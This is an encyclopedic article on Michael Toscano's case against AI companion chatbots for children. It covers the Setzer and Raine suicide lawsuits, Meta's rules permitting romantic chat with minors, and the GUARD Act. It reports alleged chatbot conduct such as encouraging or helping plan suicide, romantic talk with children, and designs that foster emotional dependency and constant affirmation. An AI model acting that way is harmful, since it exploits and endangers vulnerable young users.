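# Michael Toscano on AI companion chatbots and children

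## Toscano's response to the teen-suicide lawsuits and the Meta chatbot rules

Michael Toscano is an American writer and policy researcher who works on technology and family life. He is a senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a US think tank on marriage and the family, and directs its Family First Technology Initiative. He argues that chatbots built to act as friends or lovers prey on children and compete with the family, and he wants the law to restrict them. To support this, he has cited the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose parents blamed chatbots and sued the companies that made them. He has also cited a 2025 news report that internal rules at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let its chatbots flirt with children.

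Toscano previously worked in education and fundraising. He was a research fellow and later director of research projects at the National Association of Scholars, a conservative-leaning group of academics, and wrote *What Does Bowdoin Teach?* (2013), a report on a liberal arts college, with its president, Peter Wood. He then raised money for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and for The King's College, his alma mater, according to *Introducing Our New Executive Director* from the Institute for Family Studies (IFS). He has since moved from executive director of IFS to his present post at its Family First Technology Initiative, according to *Michael Toscano*, his author page at the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy. The initiative publishes research and model policies, and IFS credits it with more than a dozen laws around the country on children's online safety, according to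 its *Family First Technology Initiative* page.

Much of that work concerned smartphones and social media. In *App Stores Are Enabling Online Abuse of Kids*, Hayden, Toscano and Morell (2025) urged Congress to make app stores verify ages and get a parent's permission before a child downloads anything. Toscano has since spent more of his time on chatbots. In May 2026 he discussed them on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)*, and in September 2026 he and two co-authors published *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, an article on a poll about AI in the classroom.

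### AI companions and the teenagers who use them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. The user typically picks or invents a character and talks with it by text or voice, sometimes every day for months. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* lists the human-like traits these products share: they speak in a human voice, have memory, and express needs and desires. An AI romantic companion plays a girlfriend, boyfriend or sexual partner.

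A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is a tool for many tasks, from homework to programming. In practice, the boundary between these and companion chatbots is blurred, because people confide in general-purpose chatbots too, and Brookings counts ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI among the products with companion features. Toscano's examples involve both kinds of chatbot, since Setzer used an app built around invented characters and Raine used ChatGPT.

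The best-known figures on teenage use come from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. Its 2025 survey covered a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17, according to ExpertClick's *AI Companions for Kids*. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and that 13% used one daily. According to a summary from UT Austin, 52% were regular users, meaning they used one at least a few times a month.

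The 72% figure includes teenagers who have used a companion only once, and narrower questions give much smaller numbers. Brookings cites another report in which 15% of teenagers used chatbots for companionship and 18% for advice on personal issues. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since a teenager who tried a character for fun would count toward the 72% but could truthfully say they don't use chatbots for companionship.

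### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024. He had been talking for about ten months with characters on Character.AI, especially one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Users create most of its characters, and investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars by March 2023, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

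In October 2024 Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. According to Common Sense Media (2024), she alleged that they had knowingly designed and marketed a predatory chatbot to children, causing her son's death. She described his relationship with the chatbot as emotionally and sexually abusive. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Google was a defendant because it had hired the startup's founders in 2024.

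Character.AI said at the time that it was heartbroken by the death, and it announced new protections for minors, including a notice that points users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. In court it argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge let most of the suit go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Garcia called this an "unprecedented procedural victory" in Crisis Magazine's *A Grieving Mother’s Call to Action*, where she also wrote that she had found no US law protecting children from such products. The ruling meant that her allegations, if true, could support a verdict, but the judge did not decide whether they were true.

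No jury took up that question. According to a court filing on January 7, 2026, Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle Garcia's suit. The companies also agreed to settle cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the settlement was "in principle", that its terms were secret, and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By October 2026 Dupré was describing the suit as settled.

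Character.AI had changed its product before the settlement. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, limit their daily chat time until then, and add new age checks. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The announcement came a day after two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar AI companions for everyone under 18.

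Character.ai entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a firm keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale, on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". On December 2 it named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million for the app, brand and AI models. Disney successfully bid $20 million for certain of the company's legal claims and a license to some of its intellectual property. The app is to keep running under the new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

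In March 2025, Toscano wrote about Setzer's death in a response to the White House's request for public comment on its planned AI strategy. The suit was five months old, and the judge had not yet decided whether it could proceed. *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Hayden, 2025) made five recommendations on behalf of IFS, where Jared Hayden was a policy analyst. The last was to protect minors from AI-related harms. Toscano and Hayden argued that so much human contact now happens through screens that children can easily mistake a chatbot for a person. They cited Setzer as the example, writing that a Character.AI chatbot had "encouraged" him to take his own life. They also called AI sexual and romantic companions "predatory" and asked the administration to keep them off the US market altogether.

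Six months later, he returned to the case with Ken Burchfiel, a research fellow at IFS. In *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, Toscano and Burchfiel (2025) presented a poll showing broad public support for restrictions on chatbots. They opened with the events that they believed made restrictions urgent. In more vivid language than before, they wrote that a chatbot had "seduced" Setzer and that he had died in order to "come home right now" and be with it forever.

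Both passages state Garcia's allegations as fact. Even after the settlement, Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) attributed to her the claim that the chatbot encouraged her son. Toscano and Hayden's footnote also cites a more tentative source, Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide". Roose quoted an earlier message in which the Daenerys character told the boy not to talk of hurting himself. That is hard to reconcile with The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), which says the character never de-escalated the situation.

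The case for "encouraged" rests largely on the last messages. *The Perils of AI Chatbots and Canada's Online Safety Vacuum* (Coronado Doria, 2025) quotes the character asking Setzer to "come home to me as soon as possible". The words that Toscano and Burchfiel quote were Setzer's own. He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character urged him to do so. Garcia took this as an invitation to die, but it can also be read as a program continuing a romance without understanding what he meant. "Encouraged" fits that second reading less well, though the reading hardly excuses the company, since a product that cannot tell romantic talk from suicidal intent is dangerous to a suicidal child.

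Toscano was not the only one to drop the qualifier. Brookings says the chatbot "convinced the boy to kill himself", a stronger claim than Toscano's. The Daily Signal's *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children* (2025), by another author, attributes the description of an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship to unnamed "investigators", but it was Garcia's own.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, read his conversations with ChatGPT afterward, and in August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. Adam had started using the chatbot for schoolwork. His parents allege that over several months it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and helped him plan his death. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn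 and negligence.

Matthew Raine repeated the main charges under oath before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. According to Find Way's *Parents of deceased teen Adam Raine urge Senate to act* (2025), he testified that ChatGPT had encouraged his son Adam to isolate himself from friends and family and had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Garcia testified at the same hearing.

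OpenAI first offered condolences and acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and in September 2025 it introduced parental controls. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Garcia's case, by contrast, was settled before trial.

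Toscano and Burchfiel wrote their article after the suit was filed but before OpenAI answered it. They referred to "the news that OpenAI's ChatGPT conspired with" Raine in planning his suicide. His parents had alleged something of the kind, but Toscano and Burchfiel did not indicate that the account came from one side of a lawsuit. His father, Matthew Raine, used language at least as strong when he told the senators that a homework helper had turned into a "suicide coach", but a policy article carries different obligations from a bereaved father's testimony.

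"Conspired" also goes beyond the suit, while "helped" would not have. People who conspire share a purpose, but the Raines do not need to prove that ChatGPT had one, because their claims concern how OpenAI designed the product, what it tested and what warnings it gave. The suits against Character.AI also concerned the company's conduct, with claims of negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. Toscano's preferred remedies target companies too. In the same article, he and Burchfiel argue that families should be able to sue AI firms, and a careful account of what OpenAI allegedly did would have supported that argument better than blaming the chatbot with the word "conspired".

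Two months later, Toscano and Hayden (2025) blamed chatbots just as firmly but named neither boy. *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* listed "AI chatbots that fuel suicidal ideation" among the ways technology companies had devastated American children.

Frazier drew a different lesson from Raine's death. In *The new talk*, Frazier granted that changes by companies and legislatures had some merit, but argued that the underlying need was for parents and teachers to talk with children about AI. Toscano wants parents to have more authority over technology, but he and Hayden have written that it is "morally unconscionable" to leave parents to defend their children against technologies that their own government helped to create.

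### Meta's chatbot rules and Grok's AI girlfriend

On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what chatbot behavior the company's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to describe children in terms that showed their attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

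Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. It said the examples had been erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that its enforcement had been uneven. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and demanded that Meta hand over drafts of the rules and name the people responsible for them. Hawley also chaired the September hearing at which Garcia and Matthew Raine testified. Torney (2025), testifying there for Common Sense Media, said that AI companions offer teenagers a "frictionless alternative to the messiness of human relationships".

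Toscano and Burchfiel wrote that Meta had "officially approved" of its AI acting romantically with minors, and quoted the rule on describing a child's attractiveness. This claim is much better supported than their sentences about the two deaths, because the evidence is a Meta document that the company authenticated. They left out that Meta had withdrawn the passages a month earlier. A rule about what is acceptable also does not show how often the chatbots behaved that way with children.

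The omission matters more for the general charge they built on it, that many AI companies were "plowing ahead" with chatbots that engage users sexually, "even with known minors". Their other example was an AI girlfriend for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They described it as a scantily clad anime character that flirts with users and rewards them for engagement. The Daily Signal's account is similar, and adds that users only had to enter a year of birth to use the sexual setting, and nobody checked it. A child could therefore get in by lying. This is evidence of a careless age limit and supports Toscano's demand for age verification that doesn't rely on the user's word, but it does not show that xAI knew which of its users were children. Of the two companies, only Meta had written rules that expressly allowed romantic talk with a child.

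## Why he thinks companion chatbots harm children and compete with the family

Toscano objects to more than chatbots that flirt with minors. In their 2025 comment to the White House, Toscano and Hayden asked the government to protect children from chatbots marketed as "friends" as well as from romantic ones, so removing the sexual content would not be enough to satisfy them. He has made this wider argument across separate pieces, mostly with co-authors. It starts with a claim about what families are for and ends with a claim about politics.

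### The family as the test of technology

Toscano and Hayden hold that people flourish only where families do. They called the family "unmatched" in its natural ability to raise healthy and productive children, and concluded that any technological program that undermines it is opposed to human flourishing. They wanted federal agencies to judge AI projects by this standard, asking, for instance, whether a project strengthens or erodes parents' authority, and whether it helps families do their work or hands that work to someone else.

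Toscano and Jon Askonas, a professor of politics, put the idea in historical context in *Technology for the American Family*, published in National Affairs. Before the late 18th century, households made much of their own cloth, candles and food, and the needs of the home governed how they did it. Industry then took over most of that production. *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025), a statement signed by dozens of prominent conservatives, argued that today's technology serves military, bureaucratic and corporate purposes instead of the needs of the home, and that it is dangerous wherever it replaces human goods rather than supplementing them. AI companions offer affection and company, which are much more central to family life than the weaving that factories took over.

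No study could settle whether the family deserves this central place, and people who put the individual first may reject that premise and still worry about chatbots. The distinction between supplementing and replacing is more useful in practice, because whether a child who talks to a chatbot then talks more or less to other people is a factual question.

### Children's trust in chatbots

Toscano and Hayden's warning that children can mistake a chatbot for a person rests on a broader claim that minors lack the maturity to use advanced technology with discernment. There is some direct evidence of such confusion in young children. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a 2026 article by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker in a pediatric journal, cites a 2021 study of children aged 6 to 10. In that study, 65% believed that an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% that they could trust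 it with a secret. The assistant was a voice assistant far less fluent than today's companion chatbots.

Teenagers can become attached to a character even when they know it is software. Prinstein (2025), chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia and Matthew Raine. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, he offered an explanation for this attachment. He said the parts of the brain that drive cravings for attention and approval mature rapidly at puberty, while the part that restrains impulses isn't fully mature until the mid-20s. A chatbot that is always available and full of praise feeds those cravings before teenagers can fully restrain their impulses. Part of his evidence is a study of how teenagers' brains respond to "likes" on social media, so applying it to chatbots is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

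The argument is stronger when it concerns children's attachment to chatbots than when it concerns their mistaking chatbots for people. Clear and frequent reminders would do much to correct that mistake, but they do much less for a teenager who already knows a chatbot isn't a person and keeps coming back.

### Counterfeit relationships and "infinite patience"

In *Secret Soulmates*, a report on young adults that Toscano helped to write, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) called romantic and sexual interactions with AI "counterfeit", which they defined as a fraudulent imitation of something that has value. Here, the thing imitated is a bond in which two people support each other and work through their differences. They argued that an AI companion cannot sacrifice anything, and that the user alone decides what to talk about and for how long. They called even that control "contrived",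 because developers design companions to nudge users toward attachment and longer use. They therefore advised against calling such a chatbot a "partner" or the interaction a "relationship".

Calling the bond "counterfeit" implies that it isn't real and that someone is passing it off as real for gain. The first accusation applies to every AI companion, romantic or not, since software gives up nothing for its user. The second is harder to defend when the user is a well-informed adult. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her chatbot her husband, said of people like herself in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*: "We're lonely, not stupid." A ten-year-old is much easier to deceive. Conservatives aren't the only ones who make the accusation. The consumer group Public Citizen used the same word in the title of *Counterfeit Companionship*, which accuses large technology companies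 of sacrificing safety for profit.

Toscano discussed companion chatbots' effect on children in the podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute published on May 26, 2026. According to the show notes, the conversation covers why "infinite patience" can harm children's growth. The notes contain no further explanation, but the phrase fits a more detailed argument that Prinstein had made to the Senate.

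Prinstein said that friendships between people involve small conflicts and misunderstandings, and that children learn empathy, compromise and resilience by working through them. A chatbot that constantly agrees offers no such practice. He described a cycle in which a teenager with weak social skills retreats to a chatbot, misses the practice that would have helped, is rejected by other people and retreats again. He added that every hour with a chatbot is an hour not spent developing social skills with humans. That is true, but how much practice a child loses depends on what the chatbot replaced. A child who would otherwise have spent the hour playing a video game alone loses little practice with friends.

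The research behind this is extensive, but most of it isn't about chatbots. Prinstein drew on decades of work on peer relations, including findings that teenagers who get along well with their peers are less likely to suffer anxiety, depression or substance abuse over the next forty years. To support his point about the value of conflict, he cited a handbook chapter on how people learn to resolve it. His evidence on chatbots is thinner. He said that studies of adolescents consistently link using AI for companionship with loneliness and worse mental health, but the work he cited is an unpublished manuscript with "young adults" in its title. Such studies also can't show whether chatbots make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek out chatbots. Prinstein acknowledged that he was relying partly on preliminary data and described some of the risks as unknown. Radesky and colleagues, who share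 his concern about lost practice, also called the research limited.

Patience also differs from agreement. A good teacher is patient with a pupil but still points out wrong answers, and Prinstein's argument applies mainly to chatbots that never correct users. Developers can change that, at least in principle, although the chief executive of the companion app Nomi.AI told Axios that chatbots' tendency to affirm users remains the hardest problem in the field. But no redesign would give a chatbot a person's needs, so a child talking to one never has to put anyone else first, as they do when a friend is tired or wants to talk about something else.

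### A rival to parents and to future spouses

The podcast's title calls AI chatbots "a rival to the family". This could mean the family a child already has or the one the child might later form, and the evidence for each is different.

In the child's present home, the worry is that a chatbot replaces a parent as confidant and adviser. Prinstein told the senators that children are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults, and more likely to trust what it tells them than what parents and teachers say. He cited a study of social media and mental health and a set of recommendations for parents and early-childhood educators, which are weak support for so strong a claim. UT Austin has reported the more direct finding that a third of teenagers choose AI companions over people for serious conversations. Some of them might otherwise have talked to a parent, though others might have told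 nobody.

Toscano is just as concerned about the family a child might later form. In the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*, he and Grant Bailey, a research fellow there, argued that human love builds the future by bringing children into the world, and that a nation whose people form romantic relationships with machines squanders its potential. This argument concerns AI romantic companions and has little bearing on chatbots that act as study partners or friends. The evidence so far comes from adults. Willoughby and colleagues surveyed people aged 18 to 30 who already had a partner, and found that heavy users of AI romantic companions reported less stable relationships but also greater satisfaction. They acknowledged that a single survey could not show whether the chatbot use or the instability came first.

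### Profit from attachment and the children most exposed

Toscano mostly blames the business model. He told Bullivant in *Putting Family First in Technology* that market pressures had led American technology companies to adopt "predatory business models that prioritize the addiction of children". He was speaking of the industry in general, but Torney similarly described companions at the Senate hearing as built to create emotional dependency and keep users on the platform.

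Radesky and colleagues described how a company could profit from a teenager's attachment to a character by charging for access to it. A chatbot that a teenager trusts could also detect when the teenager is most open to a sales pitch. Prinstein gave the example of a talking toy that acts as a toddler's friend until the parents stop paying for the subscription, then disappears from the child's life.

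*Secret Soulmates* is not quite consistent about whom the product serves. Willoughby and colleagues wrote that a companion's only programmed function is to make its user satisfied and happy, but also that developers design it to steer users toward what benefits the developer. Both can be true for a while, because satisfied users stay and pay, but they conflict when a user would be better off closing the app. How often that happens depends on how the company earns its money, so this objection applies to companions whose makers profit from time and attachment. A school or clinic that paid a flat fee for a practice tool would have much less reason to want a child hooked.

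Toscano and Hayden wrote that children who grow up without their married biological parents are "especially at risk". They cited an IFS survey of young adults, which found that those raised in such homes were more open to AI friends and partners. The survey questioned no children, and young adults' openness to AI companions doesn't show that children are harmed by them. Bailey and Toscano made a related argument about class, writing that marriage has weakened in poorer communities and left "an open wound that AI companies will exploit". A child with less company at home might plausibly look for it on a phone. But family structure is also related to income and conflict at home, and any of these might explain the survey's finding. Radesky and colleagues identified vulnerable teenagers by other traits, including loneliness, poor social skills, neurodivergence and a deep interest in fantasy,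 all of which can also occur in children from two-parent homes.

### Smartphones and the double movement

Toscano uses the example of smartphones to argue for acting on chatbots before the evidence is complete. He and Hayden blamed smartphones for screen addiction, a mental health crisis among adolescents, children's easy access to pornography and declining literacy. They believed the government, whose research had helped create the devices, could have prevented some of this damage by taking more responsibility for how companies used them. Toscano told Bullivant that lawmakers had made a further mistake with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In his view, a failed 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years would have repeated that mistake.

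Others draw the same comparison. *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, an essay on the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's site After Babel, argued that this time nobody will be able to plead ignorance. Prinstein urged Congress not to wait for long-term studies. But researchers still disagree about how much phones and social media contributed to the rise in teenage distress, and chatbots might do more harm or less. The comparison is more persuasive as a reason to act early, because a product is much harder to restrict once most children have it. Early restrictions would also deprive some children of help if companions turn out to benefit them.

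Toscano and Hayden wrote that AI is not "fated" to diminish family life, and Toscano and Bailey wrote that Americans "can collectively choose" how it affects them. One chapter of the podcast is called "Double movement politics", a term from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi argued that two forces shaped the 19th century. Markets spread into more of life, including labor and land, and society defended itself with measures such as factory laws and trade unions. The show notes also mention public pushback against the rapid deployment of AI. By analogy, AI companions extend the market into friendship and love, and age limits would protect society as the factory laws did. Toscano had already told Bullivant of an emerging "mass movement" of parents, religious leaders and officials who want technology to serve families.

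Polanyi also stressed that governments had built the free market, which fits Toscano's complaint that Washington funded the technology industry and then shielded it. But Polanyi did not think every reaction against the market was good, and he saw fascism as one response to its failures. His theory helps explain why parents and legislators push back, but they can't use it to decide which restrictions are wise.

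### What companions can offer

The legal scholar Clare Huntington wrote in *AI Companions and Family Law* that AI companions may reduce loneliness, support people who cannot get mental health treatment, and offer a place to raise sensitive subjects without judgment. She also warned that their addictiveness can undermine human relationships. The psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author listed similar benefits in *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), adding that people with social anxiety or autism can use companions to practice conversation.

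In a Stanford study reported by Axios, adults with autism practiced with a specialized chatbot called Noora and gained empathy skills that carried over into real conversations. This is good evidence that a chatbot can teach a social skill, but Noora is a rehearsal tool, so the study is weak evidence about an app that offers a permanent girlfriend. Axios also described ElliQ, a companion robot that reminds older adults to take their medication and contact other people. Its maker says each user interacts with it about 50 times a day, but that figure measures use rather than well-being, and it would alarm most parents if the user were 14. Prinstein cited studies of adults in which companions eased loneliness in the short term, and others in which they made it worse over time.

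Few of these findings concern children, and Frances does not think the benefits justify letting minors use companions. In 2025 he co-wrote an opinion piece in Psychiatric Times calling for a ban on AI companion products for everyone under 18.

Radesky and colleagues would permit more. They wanted no sexual content in products that minors use and limits on features that promote engagement, but they accepted a friendly manner where it serves a purpose such as tutoring or therapy. A chatbot that helped a shy 15-year-old rehearse a conversation with a classmate could meet that standard. It could arguably meet Toscano's too, since it would supplement human company rather than replace it. The harder case is an open-ended AI friend that never flirts and whose maker does not profit from longer use. Toscano's objections about marriage and the business model would not apply to it, but his objection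 that it needs nothing from the child still would. Studies of adults cannot show whether that objection outweighs the comfort such a friend might give an isolated teenager.

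## The restrictions he asks for and the GUARD Act

In March 2025, Toscano wanted the federal government to keep AI romantic companions away from adults as well as children. By September he was backing narrower rules to protect minors, along with new legal duties for AI companies. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved in April 2026, would meet some of these demands. It would bar AI companions for everyone under 18, but it would not give families a right to sue or impose a duty of loyalty on companies.

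### What he asked for in 2025

In their March comment to the White House, Toscano and Hayden proposed banning AI romantic companions from the market, with no age limit, but they asked for protection from chatbots marketed as "friends" only for minors. They did not say which agency would enforce the ban or under what law. Such apps were already on sale, so the ban would have removed products that adults were using.

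The family impact assessments Toscano and Hayden proposed would work more slowly. Federal agencies would judge AI projects by their effects on families, with harm to minors a central part of each assessment. The questions would come from a 1999 appropriations law, and the agencies would send the results every year to the officials who oversee federal AI research and to a new President's Council on Technology and the Family. The assessments could change which research the government funds, but they would do little about a privately funded companion app, and Toscano and Hayden attached no penalty to a bad result.

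In their September article for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Burchfiel turned to Congress, citing a poll in which about nine in ten Americans supported each of three measures. They called the result a mandate. One measure was a ban on chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors. This ban would not affect a chatbot that acts as a child's friend and never mentions sex.

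Another was a right to sue, which would let families take AI companies to court without waiting for the government to sue. The poll question described products that "contributed to" harms such as a child's suicide or addiction, which is easier to prove than that a chatbot was the main cause. Garcia and the Raines sued without such a law, using ordinary claims such as negligence. A statute could settle disputes that arise early in these cases, including whether a chatbot counts as a product, but it could not remove a First Amendment defense.

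A right to sue is also worth little if users have agreed to private arbitration in an app's terms of service. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate panel that a right ending in secret arbitration is "a right in name only" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The day before, Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin had introduced a bill to keep such agreements from applying when a minor is harmed online. Toscano and Burchfiel did not discuss arbitration.

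The third measure, a duty of loyalty, would require AI companies to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. It addresses Toscano's complaint about the business model more directly than a ban does. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) gives the example of a companion that becomes "sad" or distant when a child doesn't log in. That design serves the company rather than the child, so a court could find a breach without deciding whether all companions are harmful.

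The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes duties of care and loyalty. It argues that they are too vague, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would cut minors off from useful material on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. This criticism applies more to a duty to prevent harm than to a duty of loyalty, which concerns conflicts of interest. Still, "best interests" is harder to define for a product with millions of users than for a doctor, who examines one patient at a time.

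Toscano also opposed federal preemption in his interview with Bullivant and in the September article, where he and Burchfiel concluded that voters do not want Congress to block the states. States have moved faster than Congress. According to ITIF, California requires companion operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Washington State requires "reasonable measures" to prevent sexual content and prolonged emotional relationships with minors, according to K-12 Dive.

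State laws can be weak too. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Toscano's goals could also conflict. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal age verification and other online safety measures. Such a deal would give Toscano the age checks he wants but prevent states from going further.

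### What the GUARD Act would do

The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's entire original text. The amended version appears in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets at least one of two further conditions:

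- It persistently expresses affection or attachment toward the user, or engages in interactions where the user makes emotional disclosures.
- It has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

Neither condition requires romance. The original definition depended on what a chatbot was designed to do, while the new one depends on how it behaves. Both definitions exclude chatbots that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose.

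Anyone using an AI companion would need an account, and the company would have to verify that the user is an adult. It would also have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check, and repeat the check periodically. Acceptable evidence would include government ID, or age information from a bank, app store or device account that the user set up with ID. Companies could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether someone is an adult. A birth date that the user types in would not be enough. Companies would have to encrypt the data when transmitting it and delete it when they no longer need it, and they could not sell or share it.

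The disclosure rules cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. A chatbot would have to begin each conversation with a clear notice that it is an AI system, and it could not claim to be human or a licensed professional. It would also have to tell users, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The committee dropped an earlier requirement to repeat the "not a human" notice every 30 minutes.

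The bill would also create two crimes, which again apply to all chatbots. A company would commit the first by offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-injury or violence. The original text also covered chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" suicide. Without those words, prosecutors would find it harder to win a case over ambiguous messages like the ones Setzer received.

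Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000, but no prison term. The same maximum would apply to each civil violation of the age or disclosure rules, up from $100,000 in the original version. The US attorney general could sue for these civil penalties, while state attorneys general could seek only court orders to stop a violation. States could keep or pass any law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the federal one. The Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

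| What Toscano asked for | Amended GUARD Act |
|---|---|
| Romantic companions off the market for everyone (March 2025) | Adults could still use them after an age check |
| Protection of minors from "friend" chatbots (March 2025) | Bars minors from AI companions, romantic or not |
| Family impact assessments (March 2025) | Not included |
| Ban on sexual chatbots for minors (September 2025) | A crime if the company knows or is reckless |
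| Right to sue (September 2025) | Not included |
| Duty of loyalty (September 2025) | Not included |
| No federal preemption (2025) | Leaves equally or more protective state laws in force |

The two proposals differ most in whom they cover. The March 2025 demand would have taken AI girlfriends off the market, while the bill would let a 30-year-old keep one after proving his age. The bill would also cut off a 16-year-old's access to a purely platonic AI friend. Toscano and Hayden wanted minors protected from such products but did not specify a ban.

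Toscano does not appear to have commented publicly on the GUARD Act. His institute, the Institute for Family Studies, praised the bill in an unsigned article, *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus* (2026), as an example of good federalism because it adopts and strengthens protections that some states have enacted. That fits his position on preemption, but it does not show whether he would accept a federal law that gives families no right to sue.

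### From introduction to a stalled bill

Hawley introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with Democrat Richard Blumenthal and three other senators. The Judiciary Committee approved the amended text 22–0 on April 30, 2026, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. By then the bill had 19 cosponsors from both parties.

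Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day. Foushee went further than the bill in *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), published by Moore's office, saying that people under 18 should not be able to interact with AI chatbots at all.

Hawley pressed the Senate majority leader, John Thune, for a floor vote, but other child-safety bills have since moved ahead. On June 29 the House passed a package, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four other proposals, including measures on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according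 to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI until after the November elections, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In mid-November, senators were trying to pass a different Hawley–Durbin bill, on lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, as part of the annual defense bill. The GUARD Act appears to have had no floor vote by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

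### Objections and replies

Critics say the bill violates the First Amendment. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the think tank ITIF, argues that the bill restricts a wide range of speech and would probably fail in court. The bill's drafters anticipated this challenge and included a finding that protecting children from AI companions is a "compelling governmental interest", the language courts use when they apply their strictest test to limits on speech. They also added a clause that would preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down one part.

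Keeping minors away from sexual chatbots looks easier to defend in court than the wider ban, because in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The wider ban also covers friendly conversation, which is not pornography, so it needs another defense. Supporters could argue that it regulates a product's design, and the Florida judge's early ruling in Garcia's case leaves some room for that argument.

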